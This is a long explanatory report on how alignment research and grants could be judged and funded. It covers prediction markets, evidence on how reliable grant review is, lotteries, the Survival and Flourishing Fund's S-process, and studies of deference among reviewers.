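| The contract pays if | Work that gets a high price | Work that gets an unfairly low price |
|---|---|---|
| An independent team gets the same result by the end of 2027 | Strong effects with clear methods and shared code | Important findings that few teams can afford to test |
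| Ten researchers vote the paper into the year's top tenth in 2028 | Well-known papers that fit the voters' own views | Correct papers on unfashionable subjects |
| A leading AI developer announces by 2028 that it uses the method | Cheap methods that are easy to add to existing training | Theory, warnings and costly safeguards |

Replication comes closest to testing whether a paper is correct, but small differences in the contract's wording can reverse the outcome. The contract would probably pay out if the new team could reuse the original training data, but probably not if the rule required answers of matched length. A trader who had noticed the difference in length could reasonably put the probability at 90% under the first rule and 10% under the second.

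A replication contract also gives high prices to trivial findings. Nearly everyone would expect a study to replicate if it found that larger models do better on a school mathematics test. The funder needs another way to judge whether a finding matters.

Settling a market by a later vote can take a paper's importance into account, but traders are then forecasting the voters' opinions. Voters who can see the price may follow it, which makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling. A better arrangement is to pay a few evaluators to study the paper for a week without seeing its price, so that traders are predicting a careful evaluation. The funder could open markets on 100 papers, commission evaluations of ten chosen at random, and cancel the trades on the rest. The prices would still reflect any bias that traders expect the evaluators to share.

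**Adoption by a developer** shows that someone was willing to use a method. But a company might adopt a technique because it makes a chatbot more pleasant, and reject another because it slows the model down. A handful of employees make these decisions, and they could trade on what they know or let their bets influence what they decide. The contract also depends on the company disclosing which methods it uses.

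A funder can use more than one criterion, but averaging the market prices would hide the differences between them. For example, a finding priced at 90% for replication and 5% for adoption may be sound work that nobody has found a use for yet, or a safeguard that companies don't want to pay for.

### Few traders and long waits

Replication markets had far more traders than the LessWrong markets. An average of 40 to 48 people traded on each classic finding. In the pooled projects, each market had 76 trades on average, and 90% of the eventual reduction in error came within the first 69 trades. Prices improved quickly at the start and little towards the end, so a market may not need to stay open for long.

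The monetary cost of a prediction market is reasonable. Holzmeister and colleagues gave each of 162 traders the equivalent of $50 to trade on 41 studies, or about $200 per study. That is less than the average ODYSSEY review costs, although it excludes the cost of the replications, and the traders received very little for their time. Finding 40 people with something useful to say about a theoretical alignment paper would be much harder than paying them.

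Thin markets are not necessarily inaccurate. A forum post, *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, found no obvious sign that Manifold markets with more forecasts were more accurate. But when a market has only one trader, the price is just that person's opinion, and a trader willing to spend enough can dominate a market of any size.

Long waits distort prices in a different way. Suppose money elsewhere earns 5% a year and a contract resolves in ten years. A $1 payment at resolution is then worth only 61 cents today. Someone who thinks "yes" is 80% likely would value a "yes" share at 49 cents, and so wouldn't buy at 50 cents. A market that opened at 50% would stay there unless someone thought the probability was above 81% or below 19%.

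The organiser can fix this by investing the stakes and adding the returns to the payouts. It can also replace the distant question with earlier ones, such as whether a monitor still works on next year's models, though the prices will then measure short-term progress. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait, but it rewards forecasters for matching one another. None of these methods works for a contract on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout.

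### Would the grant cause the success?

To decide on a grant, a funder needs to compare what would happen with and without the money. Conditional markets appear to offer this comparison. Traders bet in one market on whether a project will succeed if it gets the grant, and in another on whether it will succeed if it doesn't. When the funder decides, it cancels the trades in the market whose condition was not met and returns the stakes. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the logarithmic scoring rule suits such bets, because a bet on success given funding leaves the market's probability of funding unchanged.

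The difference between the two prices may not be the effect of the grant. Suppose half of all applicants are strong teams, which succeed 60% of the time, and half are weak teams, which succeed 20% of the time. The grant doesn't change either rate. Traders can't tell the teams apart, but the funder interviews them and then funds 90% of the strong teams and 10% of the weak ones. As a result, 56% of funded projects succeed, compared with 24% of the rest. Well-informed traders would set the prices at 56% and 24%, so the grant would appear to raise the chance of success by 32 percentage points even though it has no effect.

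The bias can also make helpful grants look harmful if a funder mostly supports neglected projects that have been struggling.

The funder could remove much of the bias by sharing everything it learns before trading closes and then deciding only on the basis of the prices. Traders who had seen the interview notes would learn nothing new about the team from the funder's decision. Some bias might remain, because traders also learn from one another. If a grant requires a price above 50%, a sceptical trader knows that her bet will count only if other people are optimistic enough to keep the price there. She should take that into account when she bets, although it has nothing to do with the effect of the money.

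Deciding by price also gives applicants a reason to manipulate the market. With b at 100 and tokens worth $1 each, an applicant seeking a $500,000 grant could push a price from 50% to 80% for $92. Raising b to 10,000 would increase the cost to about $9,200, but would also expose the funder to losses of up to about $6,900 on that market. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back down, but only if they were paying attention.

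Holzmeister and colleagues have tested a market whose prices helped decide which experiments to replicate. Traders bet on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, knowing that the team would try to replicate the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the other 17 chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. This is encouraging, though the numbers are small and a survey was almost as good.

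The random choice was meant to give people a reason to trade on every study. Without it, a bet on a study with a middling price would never pay out. To make up for the low chance of selection, the organisers multiplied the payoffs by the inverse of that chance, which is 8.5 for two studies out of 17.

Their market also avoided the problem of causation, because choosing a study for replication doesn't change whether its finding is true. An alignment funder could use the same method to decide which papers to replicate. Using it to award grants would raise the problem, because a grant is meant to change what happens.

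For grants, the best response to the causation problem is to decide some applications by lottery and cancel bets on the rest. In the example of the strong and weak teams, both prices would then be 40%, correctly showing that the grant has no effect. If the lottery decided one application in ten, the organiser would multiply payoffs by ten to keep people interested.

A funder that makes 100 small grants a year could probably manage this. A funder choosing between two large agendas would have to be willing to fund the one it considers worse, then wait years to find out whether the traders were right.

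## Do grant reviewers pick the work that succeeds?

Few funders use markets to award grants, and most ask a handful of experts to score each proposal. In health research, the field with the most evidence, proposals with better scores lead to slightly more productive research, but luck decides many individual grants. Alignment funders have designed some unusual ways to combine experts' judgements, but there is very little evidence on how well the projects they funded turned out.

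### How much depends on the reviewer

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), up to three reviewers read each application and give it a first score. A committee then discusses the more promising ones and scores them again. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality, in either their scores or their written critiques. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

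Reviewers disagreed partly because they used the rating scale differently. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A funder could correct for this by comparing each score with that reviewer's average, if every reviewer scored enough applications. That would not have been enough here, because reviewers also disagreed in their written critiques.

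The applications were also all fairly good. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that the NIH had funded all of them, some immediately and others after revision. Reviewers might agree more about a set that included hopeless proposals. But in another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, and agreement was still low on every criterion.

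Discussion did not help either. Biocompare reports that Pier's group had earlier found that it increased disagreement between different groups of reviewers. Navajas and colleagues saw a similar divergence in their audience experiment, but there the average of several groups became more accurate. A funder that convenes only one committee per proposal is still exposed to the divergence but has no other groups' judgments to average.

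Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, studied whole panels by simulating how funding decisions would change if the members' scores varied at random. They used the scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009. Each proposal went to one of 45 panels with 7 to 13 members, whose scores were averaged (Lab Online, *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*).

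| Result across the simulations | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always funded | 255 | 9% |
| Sometimes funded | 788 | 29% |
| Never funded | 1,662 | 61% |

The council funded 620 proposals, so 365 of the winners (59%) would sometimes have lost. That figure makes the process look a little worse than it is, because it includes proposals that would nearly always have won. But the simulations only reflect disagreement within each panel, and a panel of different people might have disagreed more.

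To address this, the same council later ran a randomised trial of using two independent panels in one of its fellowship schemes. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that using two panels made funding decisions more reliable and led reviewers to put less weight on applicants' track records.

Agreement is higher at some other funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement in a European Union research programme, where about three experts assess each proposal. It suggests that strong proposals may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers' scores will be close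 together even if the reviewers would rank the proposals differently.

Reviewers also find it easier to agree on what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often. Agreement was higher on the poorer applications partly because the bar for funding was high, so two reviewers could disagree about whether a proposal was fair or deficient and still both reject it.

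Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested whether disagreement depended on factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise, the research area and the depth of the review. Several factors mattered, but most of the effects were small.

### Do better scores lead to better research?

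The largest test of whether grant reviewers can predict success covers more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH scores are percentiles, and lower is better. In the original analysis, grants with scores about 10 points worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions. Reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

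Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

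Both results can be right, partly because the two analyses cover different ranges of scores. The standard deviation of the scores was 10.2 points in the full sample but only about 5.6 in the top group. With less variation in scores, there is less for them to explain. If the relationship between scores and citations is the same throughout, the two correlations are related as follows:

wide correlation = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

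Here r is the correlation in the narrow group and u is the ratio of the standard deviations, 10.2 / 5.6 = 1.82. The correlation in the top group was about 0.09, so the formula gives about 0.16 for all funded grants. The correlation would probably be higher if the sample included rejected applications.

A correlation of 0.16 is still weak, so the range of scores is only part of the explanation. The two analyses also differ in whether they emphasise the variation between individual grants or the average differences between scores. A few grants lead to famous papers and many lead to papers that hardly anyone cites, so no score could predict much of the variation in citations. But average citations can still differ usefully between scores. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a 10-point difference went with 96 fewer, which is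 a large gap when the typical grant in the group had about 128.

Some of this gap may be spurious. Fang and colleagues point out that newer grants tended to have better scores, and that citations per paper have risen over time. But the original analysis compared grants from the same year and still found a relationship, which was steepest among the best-scored grants.

Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers rank the good applications little better than chance. They calculate that if only half of these grants could be funded, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being chosen by score. That may be too high, since the 54% figure implies about 53%. This is barely better than a coin toss for one applicant, but across the thousands of grants an agency awards, a small average improvement could still justify the cost of reviewing.

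Alignment funders award far fewer grants than the NIH, so they would struggle even to detect such an improvement. Suppose a funder compared 30 well-scored grants with 30 that scored 10 points worse, and citations varied as much as they do among NIH grants. The expected gap between the groups would be 96 citations per grant, but chance alone would typically move it by about 150 in either direction.

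### What happens to rejected proposals

Studies of grant review usually follow only the funded projects. For example, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined the 227 successful applications out of 2,063 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed. The other 1,836 left no comparable results. A rejected project may never happen, or may happen later in a different form with other funding. If it goes ahead and does worse, the lack of a grant may be the reason.

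It is hard to tell whether reviewers are any good, because funders don't see how the rejected projects would have done with the same money. Suppose a funder supports 100 of 1,000 projects and 60 of those 100 succeed. If only 20% of the rejected projects would have succeeded with funding, the reviewers have done very well. If 58% would have, the reviewers have added almost nothing.

The few low-scoring proposals that get funded are poor evidence of how the rejected ones would have done. In the NIH data, about 1% of funded grants scored worse than 50, and they received more citations than expected from their scores. But officials had funded them as exceptions, presumably because they saw something promising in them. The typical proposal with such a score might have done much worse.

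A conference can trace its rejected papers to other venues, as Cortes and Lawrence did for NeurIPS. But to learn how proposals its reviewers disliked would turn out, a funder has to pay for some of them, as Si and colleagues did on a small scale.

### Lotteries and other answers to noisy scores

If reviewers can't tell which good proposals are best, a funder could choose among them by lottery. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick out the top 20% and that the funder select from those at random, and *Research Funding* makes a longer case for this kind of modified lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants when they wrote.

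A funder could also guarantee grants to the clearest winners and choose the rest by lottery. In the Australian example, it would fund the 255 proposals that always won and draw the other 365 winners from the 788 borderline cases, giving each borderline proposal a 46% chance.

A lottery saves reviewers from weighing tiny differences and makes the role of luck explicit. Its main drawback is that it discards any information in the scores, so it makes most sense for proposals with nearly equal scores. In the TASTE study, when one alignment researcher felt sure that a proposal was much better than another, colleagues usually agreed. A funder could keep those judgements and draw lots for the rest.

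Recent trials show that lotteries are practical, but not that they choose better research. The British Academy began a lottery trial for its small research grants in 2022 and reported early on that award holders came from more varied backgrounds than in earlier years, but this could be because different people applied.

A lottery would also give a funder a comparison group, which it usually lacks. The winners and losers would be similar apart from the grant, so following both would show how much the money helped. To test the reviewers as well, the funder would need to enter proposals with a wide range of scores in the lottery. It would also need to wait for results and follow many projects. If 60% of funded projects and 40% of unfunded ones succeeded, a study would need about 97 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

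Funders could also collect many more reviews by asking applicants to review one another. *Applicants as reviewers* (2026) describes a trial in which applicants wrote 1,387 reviews of 140 proposals, or about ten per proposal. A conventional panel reviewed a shortlist of 70. The average scores were similar, at 5.8 from the applicants and 5.9 from the panel, but the two groups may still have preferred different proposals. The applicants' reviews took 1,763 hours in total, compared with 279 for the panel. That is nearly 13 hours per proposal instead of two, but the work is spread over many more people.

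### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises the investor Jaan Tallinn, and sometimes other funders, on which grants to make. About 86% of the money went to work on AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025). SFF uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which it designed to favour projects that at least one expert is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

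The experts are called recommenders. A round works roughly like this:

1. Organisations apply, and the application doubles as a request for a "speculation grant", a quick early grant. People whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen decide on these requests. An organisation that gets one is guaranteed consideration in the main round.
2. Recommenders skim every eligible application and study some more closely.
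3. For each organisation, every recommender draws a marginal value curve, which gives the value of the next dollar depending on how much the organisation already has. In one earlier round, recommenders did this by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would stop being useful, and the shape of the curve in between.
4. The recommenders meet several times, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.
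5. The funder decides how much to rely on each recommender.
6. The software takes turns on the recommenders' behalf. At each turn, it gives a small amount to whichever organisation has the highest marginal value on that recommender's curves.
7. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $100,000 and consider two projects, a theory agenda and a monitoring tool. The table shows how much each recommender values the next dollar once a project has a given amount. The units are arbitrary, and the values fall in a straight line as a project's funding rises.

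| Recommender and project | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, theory | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ana, monitoring | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben, theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, monitoring | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Ana gives her first $1,000 to theory and Ben gives his to monitoring. As the money builds up, the value of another dollar falls at the same rate for both projects, so Ana always gives her next dollar to theory. Each project ends up with $100,000. If Ana had directed the full $200,000 alone, she would have given about $67,000 to monitoring, but here she gives it nothing because Ben is already funding it.

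The result would be very different if the software averaged their curves first. The first dollar would be worth 5 for theory and 8 for monitoring, and theory would get only about $31,000 of the $200,000, because Ben's view that theory is worthless would nearly cancel out Ana's enthusiasm for it.

Under these curves, an applicant who can describe a believable use for extra money is also likely to get more, even if the first $100,000 would do the same good either way. If Ben thought the monitoring tool could use at most $200,000, the value he assigns to its next dollar would have fallen to 4, rather than 6, by the time it had $100,000.

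Funding a project because it is one expert's favourite makes sense in a field where experts disagree about whole research agendas, as O'Brien and colleagues' respondents did about verifiable AI architectures. If one great success can make up for many failures, a funder should probably back some of the agendas that divide experts.

The most enthusiastic expert is often the one who has overestimated the project most. Suppose 12 recommenders estimate a project's value and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.6 points too high. Recommenders have limited budgets, so they can't fund everything they overrate, but the projects they choose will still tend to be ones they have overrated.

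SFF now also gives some weight to the average view. For the 2025 round, it added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), this recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in recommendations, and twelve human recommenders in three groups accounted for the rest. The main group had a general remit, while the other two focused on freedom and fairness. The table shows how much four AI safety organisations got from each, in thousands of dollars.

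| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |
| METR | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 |

The first two organisations each got more than a million dollars on the enthusiasm of one group, while FAR.AI got most of its money from the average view. The table can't show exactly how much the groups disagreed, because a zero may mean either that recommenders thought little of an organisation or that other people's money had already made its next dollar less valuable, as with Ana and the monitoring tool.

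For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three groups and again planned on 12 recommenders. It expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including through new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Recommenders still have to skim every eligible application but don't have to evaluate them all, so a good proposal on an unfamiliar subject could be only skimmed.

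### How other alignment funders decide

The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants, many of them to individual AI safety researchers. Its managers wrote in *April 2019* (2019) that they had chosen grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million.

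The fund has since published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which gives fictionalised versions of applications it narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception. These examples help donors see what extra money would buy. The managers score applications most precisely near the cut-off, which is sensible when time is short, but the scores of clear winners would therefore be a poor test of how well the managers can rank projects.

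The ARM Fund, which supports work to reduce risks from AI, uses a more explicit rule. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, one manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. Other managers then read both and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Scores of 4, 3 and 1 average 2.67, so approval would depend on the exact threshold. The later scorers have already read the first manager's opinion, so the scores aren't independent.

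Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) relies mainly on its own staff to judge applications. Its 2025 call for technical AI safety research began with an expression of interest of up to 300 words. The proposals in the TASTE study were about that long, and researchers agreed about them only slightly more often than chance. Grant staff may do better, since many applications are easier to tell apart than those proposals were. Still, having a second person read the expressions of interest that the first reader rejects would probably be worth the extra staff time.

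AISI's Alignment Project uses outside experts, but only late in the process. In the round that funded 60 projects, the first stage removed about 700 applications before any full proposals went to reviewers, and the final stage removed only 41. To find out how many good proposals it is missing, AISI should start by having a second team repeat the first stage on a random sample of applications.

### Did the alignment grants work out?

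Outside evaluations of alignment grants are rare. The best known is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), in which the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked into what had become of early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. He investigated each grant using public information and did not contact the grantees, both to keep the cost down and to see how much an outsider could find out.

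Sempere's method has limits. A project that published a paper leaves more evidence than one that helped somebody choose a career or abandon a bad idea. He also judged each grant knowing how it had turned out, which can make a lucky grant look like a wise one. He was not one of the fund's managers, so he had some independence, but he belonged to the same effective altruism community and no second judge checked his verdicts.

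In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Sempere later estimated that his review had contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones across 24 grants. A similar evaluation of prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three of ten. These figures only include the mistakes he knew about. Even two significant mistakes in 24 grants could matter if a funder used the verdicts to decide which managers had good judgement.

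The later evaluations add little evidence on alignment grants. Sempere's second review covered organisations rather than individual grants, and mostly left out those that appeared in an annual review of AI alignment work. The former chair's reflections list ways the Long-Term Future Fund fell short, though she felt positive about the fund overall. She knew things that no outsider could, but was also judging decisions she had helped make.

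In a stronger evaluation, fund managers would record what they expect from each project, and how likely they think it is, before paying out the grant. A few years later, at least two experts with no ties to the fund would judge each project's results without seeing the original scores. They should also look at some rejected applicants. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund turned down about 600 applications, and some of those applicants will have found other funding and done the work anyway.

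## What happens when judges defer to one another?

A fund manager who reads a colleague's assessment before scoring a proposal may learn from it or just copy it. As in a Delphi panel, deferring can improve her own score while making the group's worse. Experiments clearly show that experts move their scores towards other people's, but it is much less clear how often this leads to bad decisions. None of the main experiments involved alignment researchers.

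### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that in a deference cascade, even sensible people can copy one another into a mistake. In the paper's model, people decide one after another. Each has some imperfect evidence of their own, called a private signal, and can see what earlier people decided but not why.

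Suppose reviewers take turns saying whether an alignment proposal is strong. Half of all proposals are strong, and each reviewer's private signal is right 70% of the time. If a reviewer's signal conflicts with equally good evidence from the others, the reviewer follows their own signal.

1. The first reviewer follows her signal, so her verdict reveals it.
2. The second reviewer agrees if his signal matches. If it doesn't, the evidence is one signal each way and he follows his own. His verdict therefore reveals his signal too.
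3. If the first two disagreed, their verdicts cancel out and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. If they agreed, the third reviewer should side with them whatever her own signal, because it is only one against two.
4. The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have agreed anyway, and so learns nothing from her verdict. He faces the same two signals as she did and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

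The first two reviewers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree and the process starts again with the next two. The chance of eventually settling on the wrong answer is therefore:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%

A majority vote of nine independent reviewers would be wrong only 9.9% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is wrong for panels of different sizes.

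| Reviewers | Independent votes | Votes in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 16.0% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 15.5% |

Adding reviewers to the sequence soon stops helping, because on average only about 3.5 of them contribute evidence. In the original model, people choose at random when the evidence is tied, which makes the second verdict less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 24.7%.

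Cascades also mislead anyone who counts the verdicts. Nine favourable verdicts from independent reviewers would make it more than 99.9% likely that the proposal was strong. If the last seven reviewers were following the first two, the probability would be only 84.5%, the same as after the first two verdicts.

However, a cascade is easy to break because it is based on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people could see earlier signals as well as decisions, enough opposing evidence would eventually change the group's behaviour. Reviewers can also reveal their signals by reporting probabilities. In the example, after two favourable verdicts, a third reviewer would report a 70% chance that the proposal is strong if her own signal was unfavourable and 93% if it was favourable, so later reviewers could work out which signal she had. Panels that collect yes-or-no votes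 are therefore more prone to cascades than those that collect probabilities and reasons.

A paper submitted to one journal after another is at risk of a one-sided cascade. A referee who learns that two journals have rejected the paper has a reason to reject it too, and a third rejection makes a fourth more likely. Only rejections can build up, because an acceptance ends the process. The same could happen to a grant applicant if alignment funders tell one another whom they have declined.

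### Reasonable deference and double counting

It often makes sense to defer to someone who knows more. When a reviewer who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a specialist who is right 90% of the time, the specialist is right 79% of the time. The reviewer should therefore defer if she has to decide alone.

A panel, however, needs the reviewer to give her own view. If eight such reviewers all copy the specialist, the panel is right 90% of the time, the same as the specialist alone. If all nine report their own views independently, and the organiser counts the specialist's vote as two and a half votes, the panel is right 94.5% of the time. The organiser can account for expertise when combining the answers, but can't recover opinions the reviewers never gave.

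Double counting is a separate problem, in which several judges repeat one source. Suppose three reviewers call an agenda promising because they all read the same blog post. If the post is right 70% of the time, their shared verdict is also right 70% of the time. A funder who treated the three verdicts as independent would put the probability that the agenda is promising at 93%. This can happen even if the reviewers never see one another's scores and don't ignore any evidence of their own, so keeping scores private would not prevent it.

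### What experiments have found

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in groups of 12 to estimate quantities such as the population density of Switzerland. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates.

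When students could see other people's answers, the estimates converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The students nevertheless became more confident. This can happen because of an identity that links three quantities, all measured in squared units:

group's error = average individual error − spread of the answers

Suppose the true value is 10 and three people answer 4, 10 and 13. Their mean is 9, so the group's squared error is 1. The average individual squared error is 15, and the spread (the average squared distance from the mean) is 14. If they defer to one another and move to 8, 9 and 10, the average individual error falls to 1.67 and the spread to 0.67, but the mean is still 9, so the group is no more accurate. The true value is also now at the edge of the range of answers, so an adviser who relied on that range would be more likely to miss it.

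On average, the groups' error fell slightly, though the experiment is sometimes taken to show that social influence makes crowds less accurate. However, there was a larger gap between how sure the groups seemed and how accurate they were. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that influence can help or harm, depending on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

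Online votes show a stronger effect. For *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave some comments on a Reddit-like news site a random first vote, up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. A false up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25%. A false down-vote had no lasting effect on average, because some readers followed it while others corrected it.

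The higher scores could have come from a change in who voted instead of a change in opinion. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, says in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary of the study on his website, that they found little sign of a change in who voted. The false votes attracted more voters, but apparently not just more of the people who usually vote up, and opinions seem to have changed as well.

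Experts also change their scores after seeing other people's, even when the experts are anonymous. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 medical school faculty members to score 47 research proposals. After scoring a proposal alone, most reviewers saw an invented range of scores attributed to other reviewers, such as 2–5, which lay entirely above or entirely below their own. They changed their score in 47% of reviews, usually by one point on an eight-point scale. In the 30 reviews where reviewers saw only their own score again, nobody changed it.

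A one-point change in score can matter when few proposals win. If the organisers had used the revised scores, only two of the six winners would have kept their awards. The effect would probably be smaller in a real panel, because the invented scores had no connection with the proposals. The reviewers didn't know this, and it was reasonable for them to treat several colleagues' opinions as evidence. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers can be influenced, but not that they respond irrationally.

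After adjusting for career stage, confidence and other differences, women were about 13 percentage points more likely than men to change their scores. The most cited tenth of reviewers were about 24 points less likely to change theirs than other reviewers. A reviewer who doesn't change their score has more influence over the final average, even in an anonymous panel. The highly cited reviewers may not have earned that influence, since reviewers with more cited work gave first scores no closer to the consensus than anyone else's.

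*Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau's review of 52 experiments, describes a later paper by Lane and colleagues that pooled this experiment with a second one. Only two of the 761 reviews moved away from the invented scores. Reviewers lowered their scores by 0.75 points on average after seeing lower ones, and raised them by 0.43 after seeing higher ones. Lane and colleagues took this as a sign that sharing scores favours safe projects, because criticism carries more weight than praise. But Boudreau notes that reviewers who had started in the middle of the scale, with room to move either way, shifted down by 0.62 and up by 0.56. Among these reviewers, criticism may have carried no more weight than praise.

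*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), the largest test of herding in real peer review, found no effect. The organisers of the machine learning conference ICML chose 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer to open it for the rest. They then asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in. If the first speaker swayed the group, ICML should have accepted more papers when the most positive reviewer went first.

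In one trial of herding among reviewers, 21% of papers were accepted when a supporter was asked to speak first, compared with 25% when a critic was. The 95% interval for the difference ran from eight points lower to one point higher with a supporter first, so any herding effect was probably small. The effect could be a little over twice as large as these figures suggest, because some reviewers ignored the request, which changed who spoke first for only about 44% of papers. Even so, the trial is fairly strong evidence against a large effect.

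### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Own judgement first? | What people then saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Yes | The average, or all 12 estimates | Answers converged, but group error barely changed |
| Muchnik and colleagues | No | One false vote | An up-vote raised final scores by 25% |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Yes | Several invented scores, all on one side | 47% of reviews changed |
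| Stelmakh and colleagues | Yes | Real reviews on both sides, then an opening message | The opener's view had no detectable effect |

One explanation is that the people who voted on comments had no earlier judgement to defend, while the conference reviewers had already written full reviews. This can't be the whole explanation, because Teplitskiy's reviewers had also committed to a score and still changed it about half the time.

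The information reviewers saw probably matters more. Teplitskiy's reviewers were each alone in disagreeing with a group that appeared unanimous. At ICML, every paper in the trial had both a supporter and a critic, and reviewers could read each other's reviews before the discussion, so the opening message probably told them little new.

The conference reviewers influenced one another. The spread of their scores fell by about a fifth, but they moved towards the average of their first scores, not towards the opening speaker's score. Suppose five experts put an agenda's chance of success at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 90%, for a mean of 46%. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the spread halves and the mean stays at 46%. If instead the fifth expert is famous and the other four move halfway to that expert's estimate, the mean rises to 68%. The famous expert's estimate then has 60% of the weight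 in the mean instead of 20%.

*Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment with "likes" on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that people also herd less when they can learn about quality elsewhere. A specialist reading a paper's code has such information, but someone judging a long theoretical post in five minutes mostly doesn't.

### Deference among alignment researchers

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on alignment researchers, so the evidence is mainly researchers' complaints about deference and features of the field that could encourage it.

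Visible karma on LessWrong is the most obvious of these features. An early up-vote, especially a heavily weighted one from an established user, plausibly raises a post's final score, as false up-votes did on the news site. The size of the effect could be quite different, because LessWrong's readers may know more about the subject and take more time. High karma can also bring a post more readers without changing anyone's opinion of it.

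Some funders' procedures also make deference possible. At the ARM Fund, managers read the first investigator's assessment before giving their own scores. Suppose the investigator gives a proposal 4, and two colleagues would each give it 2 without reading the assessment, for an average of 2.67. If each colleague instead scores it one point higher after reading the assessment, the average becomes 3.33, enough to pass a threshold of 3. There is no evidence on how often this happens, and the colleagues may have learnt something from the investigation that justifies the change.

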